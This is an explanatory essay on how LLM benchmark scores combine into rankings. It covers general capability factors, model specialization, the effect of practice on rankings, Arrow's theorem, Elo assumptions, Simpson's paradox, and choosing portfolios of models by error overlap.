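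Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the method to the data behind the index. The first component explains about half the variance and is much larger than any component found in random data of the same shape. All its benchmark weights are positive, and those of the main benchmarks are fairly similar. The second component has borderline statistical significance, and the rest look like noise.

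The first component's share of one half seems low given a median correlation of 0.73. If many benchmarks were all equally correlated with one another, the share would be close to that correlation, so a share of one half suggests an average nearer 0.5. The most likely reason for the gap is that this analysis included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, which probably cover a narrower range of ability. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using the five most similar cases, and scores filled in this way can't show a strength that only one model has.

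The second component gives positive weight to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weight to tests of vision and very hard maths. Epoch calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

Epoch chose that name after seeing the results, so newer models are a better test of whether the pattern is real. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that most generations of Claude, including recent ones, have done better at software engineering than expected from their general index. The weakness in maths may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both have maths indexes within one point of their general index, while earlier models had larger gaps.

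Other evidence of specialization is less convincing. When Krakauer subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks, 7 of the 10 remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as evidence of specialized abilities beneath the general one. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If the five benchmarks have equal weights, each model's leftover scores must add up to zero, which makes their average correlation about −0.25 regardless of the models' abilities.

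He also reports that the general factor has weakened over time, explaining 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 but 64% among those released since September 2024. The later group contains only four models, as he acknowledges, so the drop could easily be chance.

### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026 a group outside Epoch extended the index to four abilities, partly because a single index cannot rank people above language models on one test and below them on another. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the science questions in GPQA, while many language models do the opposite.

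In the extended version, each model or group of people has four abilities, and each benchmark has four weights for how much it draws on each of them. An S-shaped curve turns the weighted sum, minus the benchmark's difficulty, into an expected score. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend on them most:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles
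- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from science questions and advanced maths
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as software projects
- legacy question answering, from older tests that most models now pass easily

The researchers checked how well each version predicted scores they had left out. The version with four abilities did better than the version with one by about 30 standard errors. This is strong evidence against a single ability for that dataset. But the dataset includes people, and part of the improvement may come from describing how people differ from models, so the result doesn't show how much the extra abilities help in comparing one model with another.

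The particular four abilities are much less certain. Only 6% of the table's cells contain a score, and the average model or human group has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the software produced different sets of abilities. The results mostly matched only after the researchers added two assumptions, that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last. Even then, 4 of the 10 runs gave different estimates from the others for the agentic abilities of people and of 18 older or smaller models.

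Another problem is that nobody has run current models on the benchmarks that define the legacy ability, so their scores for it come from the assumption about new releases rather than from any test. The extension is therefore better evidence that one number is too few than that four is the right number.

### What developers choose to train

The simplest explanation for specialization is that companies work harder on some skills than on others. In January 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told developers that the company had focused most of its effort for GPT-5.2 on reasoning, coding and engineering. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) reports that users had complained for weeks about the model's prose. Altman said he hoped later versions would be "much better at writing than 4.5 was", meaning the older GPT-4.5. His remarks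 are an unusually direct account of how a newer model can improve at technical work while falling behind an older one at writing, though they are not a measurement.

Claude's profile fits the same explanation, since Anthropic has concentrated on coding agents. Epoch AI uses this profile to weigh two accounts of why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats Claude's weakness in advanced maths as slight evidence for the contingent world, because progress in coding did not automatically carry over to maths.

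Some evidence, however, suggests a general ability. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, although developers are unlikely to have trained them on it. Models also rebuild software nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in popular ones. Epoch still lists the reason for the correlations between benchmark scores as an open question.

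What looks like one general ability may partly reflect model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a leaderboard of open models and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. A statistical model that separated size from capabilities fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

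If size drives much of the general factor, that would help explain why a single score works well for comparing models of very different sizes but less well for comparing models of similar size. Differences in what developers chose to train would explain more of the remaining gaps between similarly sized models.

### When every model gets the same practice

A model can also lead on a benchmark because its training included similar questions. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested how much this matters by giving every model the same preparation. They trained a separate copy of each of 61 open models on practice questions for each of 24 benchmarks, then compared the resulting 1,464 models with the originals.

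| | As released | After the same practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau between benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Share of model pairs in opposite orders | 24% | 12% |
| Variance in the first component | 70% | 86% |
| The same, for Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

The second row follows from the first, ignoring ties. Practice halved the number of reversals, and agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The 24% before practice comes from different models and benchmarks than the bivariate normal calculation and doesn't assume a bell curve, but it is close to that calculation's 23%.

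Practice might create this agreement by making the models more alike. To check, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model, before practice, predicted ordinary text from 2025, which was too new to have been in its training data. For base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, the resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after practice, with an average tau of 0.78. The order therefore seems to have existed already, and practice made it visible. For models trained to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

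Practice may do more than make a model familiar with the test. A model could receive up to 50,000 practice questions on a benchmark, which is enough to teach it new skills as well as the form of the test. The ranking after practice reflects how good each model can become with training, so a model that learns quickly may rank above one that was better at the start.

The choice of models and benchmarks also favours agreement. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a difference in size that large affects scores on almost everything. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and none involves writing software or working as an agent. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks because of anomalies during training, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Including benchmarks on which training helps less might have left more reversals.

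### Practice without a training set

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, developed a form of practice that gives a model almost no new information. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and so makes them more likely. The method has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it what kind of response the test requires.
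2. The model answers the benchmark's own questions 32 times each. The software treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it.

The second stage never uses the answer key, so any improvement has to come from abilities the model already had. To check that the models weren't just adapting to particular questions, Wang and Heckel trained some of them on half of a maths benchmark and found that accuracy was nearly the same on both halves.

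They then compared rankings on GSM8K, where models write out answers to arithmetic word problems, and MathQA, where they choose answers from a list. The correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.58 before practice to 0.91 after. Under the bivariate normal assumption, the share of model pairs in opposite orders would fall from about 30% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar increase for the same two benchmarks, with tau rising from 0.55 to 0.84. Much of the original disagreement therefore came from differences in how prepared the models were for each test, not in their mathematical ability.

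Practice also removed most of the apparent benefit of some extra training. Wang and Heckel compared a Llama model with Oat-Zero, a version of it that other researchers had trained to reason. These are the two models' percentage scores on MATH500.

| | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| Oat-Zero | 50.0 | 46.3 |

After practice, Oat-Zero's lead fell from 49 points to 6. The scores before practice come from earlier papers, so differences in how researchers ran the test may explain part of the drop. But models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, stayed ahead of the original models after practice.

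The method can fail if a model starts with too little understanding of the task. Without the first stage, one small model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses on a medical test. Voting for the most common answer also doesn't work well for computer programs, because two correct programs can look very different. The evidence therefore doesn't extend to coding agents, where some of the best-known reversals among leading models occur.

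### Preparation still matters to users

A reversal can be real for a model as released even if it disappears after practice and doesn't reflect a lasting difference in ability. If the model regularly does worse because it is unused to a certain kind of question, the reversal will appear again with new seeds and new questions of that kind.

Someone who plans to use a model as released should therefore judge it by its performance without practice. The original Llama model is useless for the problems in MATH500, whatever it could learn to do. If a company plans to train a model on its own data first, the ranking after practice is more relevant, and a model that does badly at the start may be the better choice. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready to deploy.

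A model's unfamiliarity with a benchmark's format may not matter to a user, however. A model that loses marks on MathQA because it handles lists of options badly could still be the best choice for someone who never asks multiple-choice questions. A short trial with the user's own questions, in their usual form, would show whether the weakness affects the answers.

It is hard to tell how much preparation contributes to reversals among the leading commercial models. Zhang and colleagues point out that some providers don't make it easy for customers to train their models, so outsiders often can't run the same experiment on them. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Fable 5.1 in maths but lower in software engineering, which could reflect different abilities, different preparation or both.

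## How averages, win rates and ratings hide reversals

An aggregate score combines a model's strong and weak results, so two models with opposite strengths can get the same score. This happens with averages, win rates and Elo ratings, although which model ranks higher depends on a different feature of each.

### The weights decide who leads

Most averages are weighted means. If category *k* has weight $w_k$, the weights add up to 1, and $s_{A,k}$ is model A's score in that category, the overall gap between A and B is

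$$S_A-S_B=\sum_k w_k\,(s_{A,k}-s_{B,k})$$

The gap between two models' overall scores is a weighted sum of their gaps in each category, so gaps with opposite signs cancel. In the fictitious score table at the start, A leads B by 32 points on coding, trails by 32 on maths and ties on writing. The overall gap is 32 times the difference between the coding and maths weights. If those weights are equal, the models tie overall, which hides the reversal completely. A leads overall exactly when coding has more weight than maths.

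| Model | Coding | Maths | Writing | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 48 | 65 | 65 | 71.8 | 58.2 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 65 | 65 | 59 | 71 |
| C | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 | 66 |

Model C leads narrowly under equal weights. A overtakes it once coding weighs about 6 percentage points more than maths, and B overtakes it once maths weighs about 7 points more than coding. C comes first in only about 12% of all the ways to divide the weight among the three categories.

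If A had led B in every category, no choice of weights could have put B ahead. Changing the weights can change the order of two models only if each model leads in at least one category.

Even when categories are weighted equally, those with a wider spread of scores have more influence on how models rank by average. Suppose the testers switch to harder coding questions and every model's coding score halves, to 41, 25 and 33. No model changes place in any category, but the equally weighted means are now 51 for A, 57 for B and 55 for C, so B goes from joint last to first. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, scores are a better guide to which model is ahead than to how far, but an average also depends on the size of the gaps.

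On a leaderboard built from votes, the weight of each task type depends on what users ask. About 30% of the Arena prompts that Jung and colleagues sorted concern software and AI, and versions of the question "How many times does the letter 'r' occur in 'strawberry'?" appear 205 times. Someone looking for a model to write legal letters therefore gets a ranking weighted towards the interests of software developers.

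Ordinary benchmarks can be lopsided too. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a school science test that also covers physics, chemistry and geography. They propose a measure called Harmony, which is close to 1 if a benchmark's parts are similar in size and a model does about equally well on each:

$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i\propto w_i\exp\!\left(-\Big(\frac{a_i-\mu}{b}\Big)^2\right)$$

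Here *k* is the number of parts, $w_i$ is the share of questions in part *i*, $a_i$ is the model's accuracy on that part, and μ is the model's overall accuracy. The value *b* grows with the spread of the model's accuracies. A benchmark with two parts, one nine times the size of the other, has a Harmony of 0.47 even for a model that is equally accurate on both.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated Harmony for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed questions too similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on high-Harmony benchmarks but shifted significantly on low-Harmony ones, so over-represented material had been affecting the low-Harmony scores.

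Harmony doesn't detect reversals, though, because it measures one model at a time. On the example table, the formula gives both A and B a Harmony of 0.98, despite their opposite strengths, and gives C a 1. A model that scored 70, 65 and 60 would also get 0.98, because *b* adjusts to the spread. Harmony is therefore more useful for finding lopsided benchmarks than for finding specialized models.

A weighted mean is still useful to a company if the weights match the shares of coding, maths and writing in its work. The mean is then the share of its tasks that the model should get right. A company that does 60% coding and must use one model for everything should choose A, even though B is far better at maths.

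Many published rankings also change little under different weights. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks, ranks 13 models by the mean of nine measures, three computed by formula and six scored by a language model. Either giving the two groups equal weight or replacing the mean with the median reverses only one of the 78 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of 0.974 with the published ranking). *DashArena* (2026) tests how well eight models build interactive dashboards. Leaving out any one topic reverses at most two of the 28 pairs and moves no model more than two places.

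These tests cover a single kind of work, so large reversals should be rare. They show that the exact weights matter little when the categories are alike. A benchmark that combines coding, maths and creative writing could be much more sensitive to the weights.

### Win rates depend on the other models

The mean win rate avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the models in each category. Halving every coding score would leave it unchanged. But adding a third model can reverse the order of two others, which can't happen with averages.

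In the example, A and B each have a mean win rate of 0.417. Adding a weak model, D, that scores 60 on coding, 40 on maths and 40 on writing puts A ahead of B. Adding model E instead, with scores of 40, 60 and 40, puts B ahead of A by the same margin.

| Models in the table | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.667 |
| With D | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.778 |
| With E | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.778 |

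The scores of A and B are the same in every row. A beats D in all three categories, while B beats it only on maths and writing, so D's arrival gives A one more win than B. With *n* models in the table,

$$W_A-W_B=\frac{\text{average number of places by which A ranks above B}}{n-1}$$

where $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the mean win rates, and a category in which B ranks higher counts as negative. D finishes between A and B on coding, so it stretches A's lead there from two places to three. B's lead on maths stays at two places. The win rate is therefore another sum of opposite gaps that cancel, with the size of each gap measured by how many other models happen to fall inside it.

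An average of scores can't change in this way, because each model's mean depends only on its own results. HELM uses mean win rate for its core ranking, but some of its leaderboards, such as Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), report mean scores.

### What Arrow's theorem proves

A different rule might avoid the problem of added models and still use only rankings. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every such rule has some defect. His theorem is about elections, where voters rank candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for benchmarks by treating each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. No rule that turns the rankings on separate tasks into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

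- **No dictator:** no single task always determines the overall order, whatever the other tasks show.
- **Unanimity:** a model that beats another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- **Independence:** the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on which other models are in the table.
- **Universality:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three models.

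Mean win rate fails on independence, as models D and E showed. Majority voting, which puts one model above another if it wins on more tasks, satisfies independence but may not produce a ranking at all. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks, in which three models (here P, Q and R) finish in these orders:

| Number of tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | P | Q | R |
| 3 | Q | R | P |
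| 2 | R | P | Q |

P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. The majority results form a cycle, so there is no best model.

The theorem applies only to rules that use ranks, so it doesn't cover average scores, which have the problem of scale instead. It proves that every rule based on ranks fails on some possible table, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur. If every task ranks the models in the same order, mean win rate and majority voting both return that order, and adding a model doesn't change how the others are ranked.

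### More disagreement, less stability

To measure how serious the problem is in practice, Zhang and Hardt took seven benchmarks that use average scores and replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task towards chance without changing the models' expected order, and affects the overall ranking in the same way as lowering the task's weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that disturbed the ranking most.

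The more the models' order differed from task to task, the more the overall ranking could change. These differences had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of model pairs that switched order, and 0.77 with the largest change in any one model's rank. Both correlations may be somewhat inflated, because the results appear to include two artificial benchmarks at opposite extremes, one with identical tasks and one with random scores.

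On the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six tasks rank models very differently, 54% of pairs among the top 100 models switched order, and one model moved about 85 places. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, only 12% of pairs switched order.

For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and added lower-ranked models to change the order of that top fifth as much as possible. The correlations with disagreement were weaker, at 0.61 and 0.50. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model could move half the length of the list or more. However, seven of the eleven had only 26 models, so the top fifth was about five models and half the list was two places.

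Part of this result follows from algebra. If A beats B on every task, changing the task weights or adding models can't put B ahead, so the overall order can change only for pairs whose order differs between tasks. Benchmarks whose task rankings differ more have more such pairs. The experiments add an estimate of how far rankings can move.

This is a worst-case estimate, because Zhang and Hardt allowed their search to scramble about 99% of the answers in a task, which practically removes it from the benchmark. The ranking on a benchmark meant to cover both coding and maths should change when the coding questions are removed. When they required at least half of the answers in each task to stay intact, 13% of pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard switched instead of 54%, although one model still moved about 45 places.

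### When one sound ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to handle every possible combination of rankings, a condition called universality, but real tables may contain only combinations that can be aggregated consistently. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for tables whose rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each ranking peaks at one point and places models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With an odd number of single-peaked rankings, majority voting always gives a consistent order and meets all of Arrow's conditions except universality.

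With three models, the rankings are single-peaked exactly when at least one model never comes last. P, Q and R each come last on some task, so their rankings are not single-peaked. Among A, B and C, Model C never comes last, so it sits between A and B on the line. The model at one end ranks first on coding, the model at the other end ranks first on maths, and C ranks first on writing. C beats A on two of the three categories and B on two of the three, so the majority ranking puts it first, and adding weak models to the table doesn't change that.

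Gordienko and colleagues tested how often this structure occurs on MMLU, using HELM's results for its 57 subjects. They treated measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and answer length, as the voters, and checked whether these measures rank the models compatibly within a subject. They tried 3,486 combinations of models and measures.

| Measures included | Rankings single-peaked on all 57 subjects |
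|---|---|
| Any | 40.9% of combinations |
| Accuracy measures only | 99.0% |
| At least one efficiency measure | 33.1% |

The 99% figure means little because the four accuracy measures are nearly identical, differing mainly in how much extra text they allow around the right answer. The figure for combinations with efficiency measures is more informative, since speed and accuracy often conflict. Most of the combinations had only three to five models, and the structure becomes rarer as the number of models grows.

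Majority voting can work without single-peaked rankings. It gave a consistent order in 94% of the individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. But when Gordienko and colleagues searched specifically for circular results among accuracy and efficiency measures, they found at least one such result in 51 of the 57 subjects.

The study doesn't show how often rankings on coding, maths and writing are single-peaked. Even if they usually are, a consistent overall ranking can still hide reversals. For example, the rankings of A, B and C are single-peaked, and majority voting places C first, with A and B tied. A buyer who saw only that result would not know that A and B are at opposite extremes on coding and maths.

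### One strength per model

Elo ratings assume that each model has a single strength. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, the formula gives A a 76% chance of beating C, even if nobody has compared the two.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* on 1.8 million Arena votes about 129 models and found that it fails for closely related models. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. Between two versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the ratings predicted, so a model predicted to win 70% of votes would win 76%. The researchers think this happens because similar models share most of their quirks, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

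The errors matter to a developer that wants to know how much better its new version is, but correcting for them barely changed the order of the models on the leaderboard. Bakshi and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against the single-strength assumption, but they also support the rankings that depend on it.

However, their main test can't detect a reversal that cancels out. Suppose A wins 80% of its votes against B on coding and 20% on maths. Separate ratings would put A 241 points ahead on coding and 241 behind on maths. If half of the votes concern coding, A wins 50% overall and the two models get equal ratings. Those ratings predict the pooled result perfectly but the separate results badly. If coding makes up 60% of the votes, A wins 56% overall and leads by 42 points. As with weighted means, which model leads depends on the mix of prompts.

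Voters' preferences can cancel out in the same way. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that groups of LMArena voters differ substantially in which of two models they prefer. One rating can't represent two groups with opposite preferences, however many people vote.

### Simpson's paradox is a different problem

A total can also mislead when the ranking is the same for every task type. In Simpson's paradox, one model does better on every type but has the lower total because the models were given different mixes of tasks. For example, if Model F is given mostly coding tasks and Model G mostly writing tasks, which are easier, F can score higher on both types and still have the lower total.

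| Model | Coding | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 480 of 800 (60%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | 660 of 1,000 (66%) |
| G | 100 of 200 (50%) | 640 of 800 (80%) | 740 of 1,000 (74%) |

F leads G by 10 points on both task types but trails by 8 overall, because the two models' totals weight the task types differently. Using the same weights for both models corrects this. If each task type counts for half, F averages 75% and G 65%.

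Simpson's paradox can't occur if all the models answer the same questions, because each category then has the same weight for every model, and a model that leads in every category also leads overall. It can occur on leaderboards with missing scores and on those built from votes, where each model gets a different set of prompts, and Bradley–Terry ratings don't correct for this.

Changing the weights in an average cannot reveal a reversal that the average hides. Any set of weights puts A ahead of B, B ahead of A, or the two level, and none of these results shows that the better model depends on the task, which is visible only when each task type is scored separately.

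### All-rounders and specialists

How much a specialist loses in an aggregate depends on how the aggregate scores last-place finishes. Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Lost in Aggregation* with tabular models, which predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. These aren't language models, but their leaderboards use the same kinds of aggregate. The benchmark they used, TabArena, compares 27 models on 51 datasets.

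Tschalzev and colleagues added imaginary models to the leaderboard's results. One that finished sixth on every dataset came first overall by Elo rating and by average rank, although it was never the best choice for any dataset. Another finished first on some datasets and last on the rest. Even when it was first on more than half of them, it missed the top ten on four of the leaderboard's five main measures.

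The arithmetic of average rank shows why. There are 28 models, including the imaginary one, so a specialist that comes first on 28 datasets and last on the other 23 has an average rank of 13.2. To beat the model that is always sixth, it would have to come first on at least 42 of the 51 datasets. The harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives much more credit for first places, was the exception among the five measures. By that measure, where lower is better, the specialist scores 1.8 and the model that is always sixth scores 6.

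Real models show the same pattern less dramatically. RealMLP topped the leaderboard when TabArena first appeared, but it reaches the best performance on only two datasets, and on each another model does about as well. It ranked first mostly because it avoided bad results. TabICLv2 and TabPFN-2.5 have similar overall results, but each is the only model to reach the best performance on several datasets. A user who treated them as interchangeable would lose accuracy on some of those datasets.

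Nine of the 27 models were uniquely best on at least one dataset. Chance may account for some of these cases, because Tschalzev and colleagues picked the model with the lowest error on each dataset and then tested its lead on the same results. Being uniquely best also depends on which other models are in the benchmark. Adding a near-copy of a specialist would leave neither model uniquely best, although the specialist would be just as useful as before.

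There is a good reason to make it hard for a specialist to reach the top, which is that a developer can manufacture one by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, and their data covered 4,507 models. These are the medians over all the models:

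| Method of ranking | Tasks needed to reach first place |
|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 of 24 |
| Average score | 13 |
| Median score | 12 |
| Majority voting | 12 |

The mean win rate is the hardest to manipulate because a model that comes first on a task gets at most one win over each rival, however large its margin. With an average, a developer can gain many points by raising a model's scores on a few hard tasks from low to perfect.

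But a ranking rule that blocks a model whose developer trained it on half of the test also blocks a model that is truly unbeatable on half of the tasks and mediocre on the rest. The two models have much the same scores, and the rule uses only scores, so it can't reward one without rewarding the other.

### When a single score is the better guide

Tschalzev and colleagues accept that aggregates are good for finding a default model to use when the tasks are unknown. Model C, for example, is the best choice under only 12% of possible weightings, but it scores 66 under all of them, while A's weighted mean ranges from 48 to 82 and B's from 50 to 80. Someone who had to choose before knowing the tasks would get the highest expected score from C and take no risk. They would lose points by choosing C only if they could have used a different model for each category, because the best scores in the three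 columns average 76.

A single score is also useful for tracking progress over time, because models released years apart rarely reverse. It can still hide a decline on one kind of work, such as the worse writing that users noticed in GPT-5.2. Mean win rates are a poor choice for tracking progress because they fall as competitors improve. If the original table gained two models that beat all the existing ones, C's mean win rate would drop from 67% to 33% even though C had not changed.

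The strongest argument for combining categories is that small categories are noisy. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared how 15 benchmarks rank 11 models and treated disagreement with other benchmarks in the same field as a sign of poor quality. This is often reasonable within a field, but it would be a mistake across fields, where disagreement may reflect real differences in ability. Of the 15, AIME 2024 agreed least with the others in its field, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.52, and it has only 30 questions.

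Suppose a benchmark has ten categories of 50 questions each, and two models score near 50%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the gap between them has a standard error of about 7 points in one category but only 2.2 points over all ten. The overall gap therefore estimates the true gap in a category better than that category's own result does, unless the true gap typically varies by more than about 7 points between categories.

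For two models whose strengths differ by 3 or 4 points between categories, the overall score is therefore a better guide to which is better at coding than results on 50 coding questions. But when A leads by 32 points on one task and B leads by 32 on another, even 50 questions on the relevant task are a much better guide than the average.

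## Reporting results and choosing models when strengths differ

A buyer who can use several models can pick the best one for each kind of work. In the fictitious score table, that means A for coding, B for maths and C for writing. Used this way, the three models average 76, while C, the best single model, averages 66.

### Why ten points is an upper limit

Measured scores overstate the gain from choosing the top scorer in each category, because that model has often been lucky. Suppose ten equally good models each answer 100 questions and score near 50%. By Wang's rule of thumb, the top scorer will typically seem about 5 points better than the group's average, but choosing it gains nothing. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) calls this bias the optimizer's curse, a term from decision analysis, and corrects for it when estimating what a set of models could achieve. The bias is small where one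 model is far ahead, as A is on coding, and larger where several are close.

The buyer also has to know what kind of task each request is. If sorting software mistakes a maths problem for coding and sends it to A, the expected score is 48 instead of 80. Let *q* be the share of requests that the software sorts correctly, with its mistakes split evenly between the other two categories. The average score is then

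$$60+16q$$

or 74.4 if the software is right 90% of the time. The three models together beat C alone whenever *q* is above 37.5%, hardly better than sorting at random. Mistakes are this cheap only because A, B and C have nearly the same mean. If one model were much stronger overall, sending its work elsewhere by mistake would cost more.

Real models rarely have such opposite strengths. Madhyastha (2025), in *Task-Aware Evaluation and Error-Overlap Analysis for Large Language Models*, rescored the HELM answers of 17 models using checks suited to each kind of task. For maths, a program tested whether two answers were the same number, so 1/2 matched 0.5. For instructions, it checked whether answers followed rules such as those on word limits and punctuation. These are the percentage scores of five of the models.

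| Model | Multiple choice | Following instructions | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.7 | 84.5 | 79.4 |
| Grok 4 | 58.9 | 86.2 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 57.6 | 86.2 | 63.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 56.6 | 85.1 | 64.5 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 53.5 | 84.4 | 80.0 |

No model is the sole leader in all three columns, and some pairs of models change order between columns. Kimi K2 beats GLM 4.5 Air by 3 points on multiple choice but trails it by more than 15 on maths. The best scores in the three columns average 75.9, though, and Grok 4 averages 75.6. Using the best model for each task would gain only 0.3 points over using Grok 4 throughout, which could easily be noise, since Madhyastha did no significance tests. Reversals further down the table don't matter to a buyer who can use Grok 4 for everything.

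The wrong measure can also hide a gap of more than 60 points between models. One common measure is how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. By that measure, GPT-5 scores 3.7% and OLMoE, a small open model, scores 3.5%, although OLMoE gets 13.7% on maths.

### Whether two models fail on different questions

Two models with the same total can still help each other if they fail on different questions. Testers usually measure this with the Jaccard index. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of questions that models A and B get wrong, their error overlap is

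$$J=\frac{|E_A\cap E_B|}{|E_A\cup E_B|}$$

or the number of questions both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If each model gets *e* questions wrong, someone who always knew which of the two to trust would avoid

$$e\times\frac{1-J}{1+J}$$

of those errors. For two models that each miss 20 questions out of 100, an overlap of 60% means that they share 15 errors. Perfect choices between them would raise the score from 80 to 85. With complete overlap there would be no gain, and with none the score would reach 100.

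The gain from choosing between models can be small when both are among the strongest. *FinGREAT* (2026), a benchmark in which models classify passages from financial documents, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate on 483 passages. At least one of them was wrong on 43 passages, and both were wrong on 27. Each made 35 errors, 8 of which the other avoided. Choosing the better model for every passage would raise accuracy from 92.8% to 94.4%.

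Two leading models can differ much more on harder and more varied work. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify the real problem in a piece of office work without a hint. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 61 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but only 26 of those were the same tasks. These shared passes made up 31.7% of the 82 tasks that at least one model passed. The share would have been 77% if Opus had passed every task that GPT-5.4 did. Together, the two models passed about a third more tasks than Opus alone.

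Part of that difference may be random variation between runs, because two runs of the same model also succeed on different tasks. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that when models reviewed work for mistakes, separate sessions with the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions with different models shared 37% to 46%. Much of the apparent difference between two models would therefore remain if a tester ran one of them twice. A low overlap between models is evidence of different strengths only if it is clearly below the overlap between reruns of the same model.

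Overlap also depends on how many errors the models make. If two models fail independently, each with probability *e*, their expected overlap is about *e*/(2 − *e*). This is about 11% for models that miss a fifth of the questions and 67% for models that miss four fifths. Madhyastha found overlaps of 57% to 62% among four OLMo models on GPQA, a hard science test, and interpreted this as some diversity. But these models get only 23% to 38% of multiple-choice questions right, so independent errors alone would produce overlaps of roughly 48% to 57%.

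Madhyastha's error overlaps for stronger models are 68% to 83% on instructions and 55% to 63% on maths, which suggests that two models are more likely to complement each other on maths. But the maths figures are hard to reconcile with the score table. Grok 4 fails 18.2% of the maths problems and GPT-OSS (120B) fails 37.1%. Even if GPT-OSS failed every problem that Grok 4 failed, their overlap would be 49%, but the published figure is 61.8%. This may be because the overlap calculation counts answers the program couldn't read as errors, which would make the models look more alike than they are.

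*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, a measure that depends less on accuracy. On a question with four options, random errors would match a third of the time. The study covered more than 350 models and found 60% agreement on one leaderboard. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models. The models a buyer is most likely to consider may therefore complement each other least.

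### Portfolios

A portfolio is a small set of models chosen to do well together. The next model to add is the one that handles the most tasks that the set still gets wrong, which may not be the next one on the leaderboard. In the global ranking from 2025 Arena votes, three of the top six models are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and someone who already has one gains little from adding the other two.

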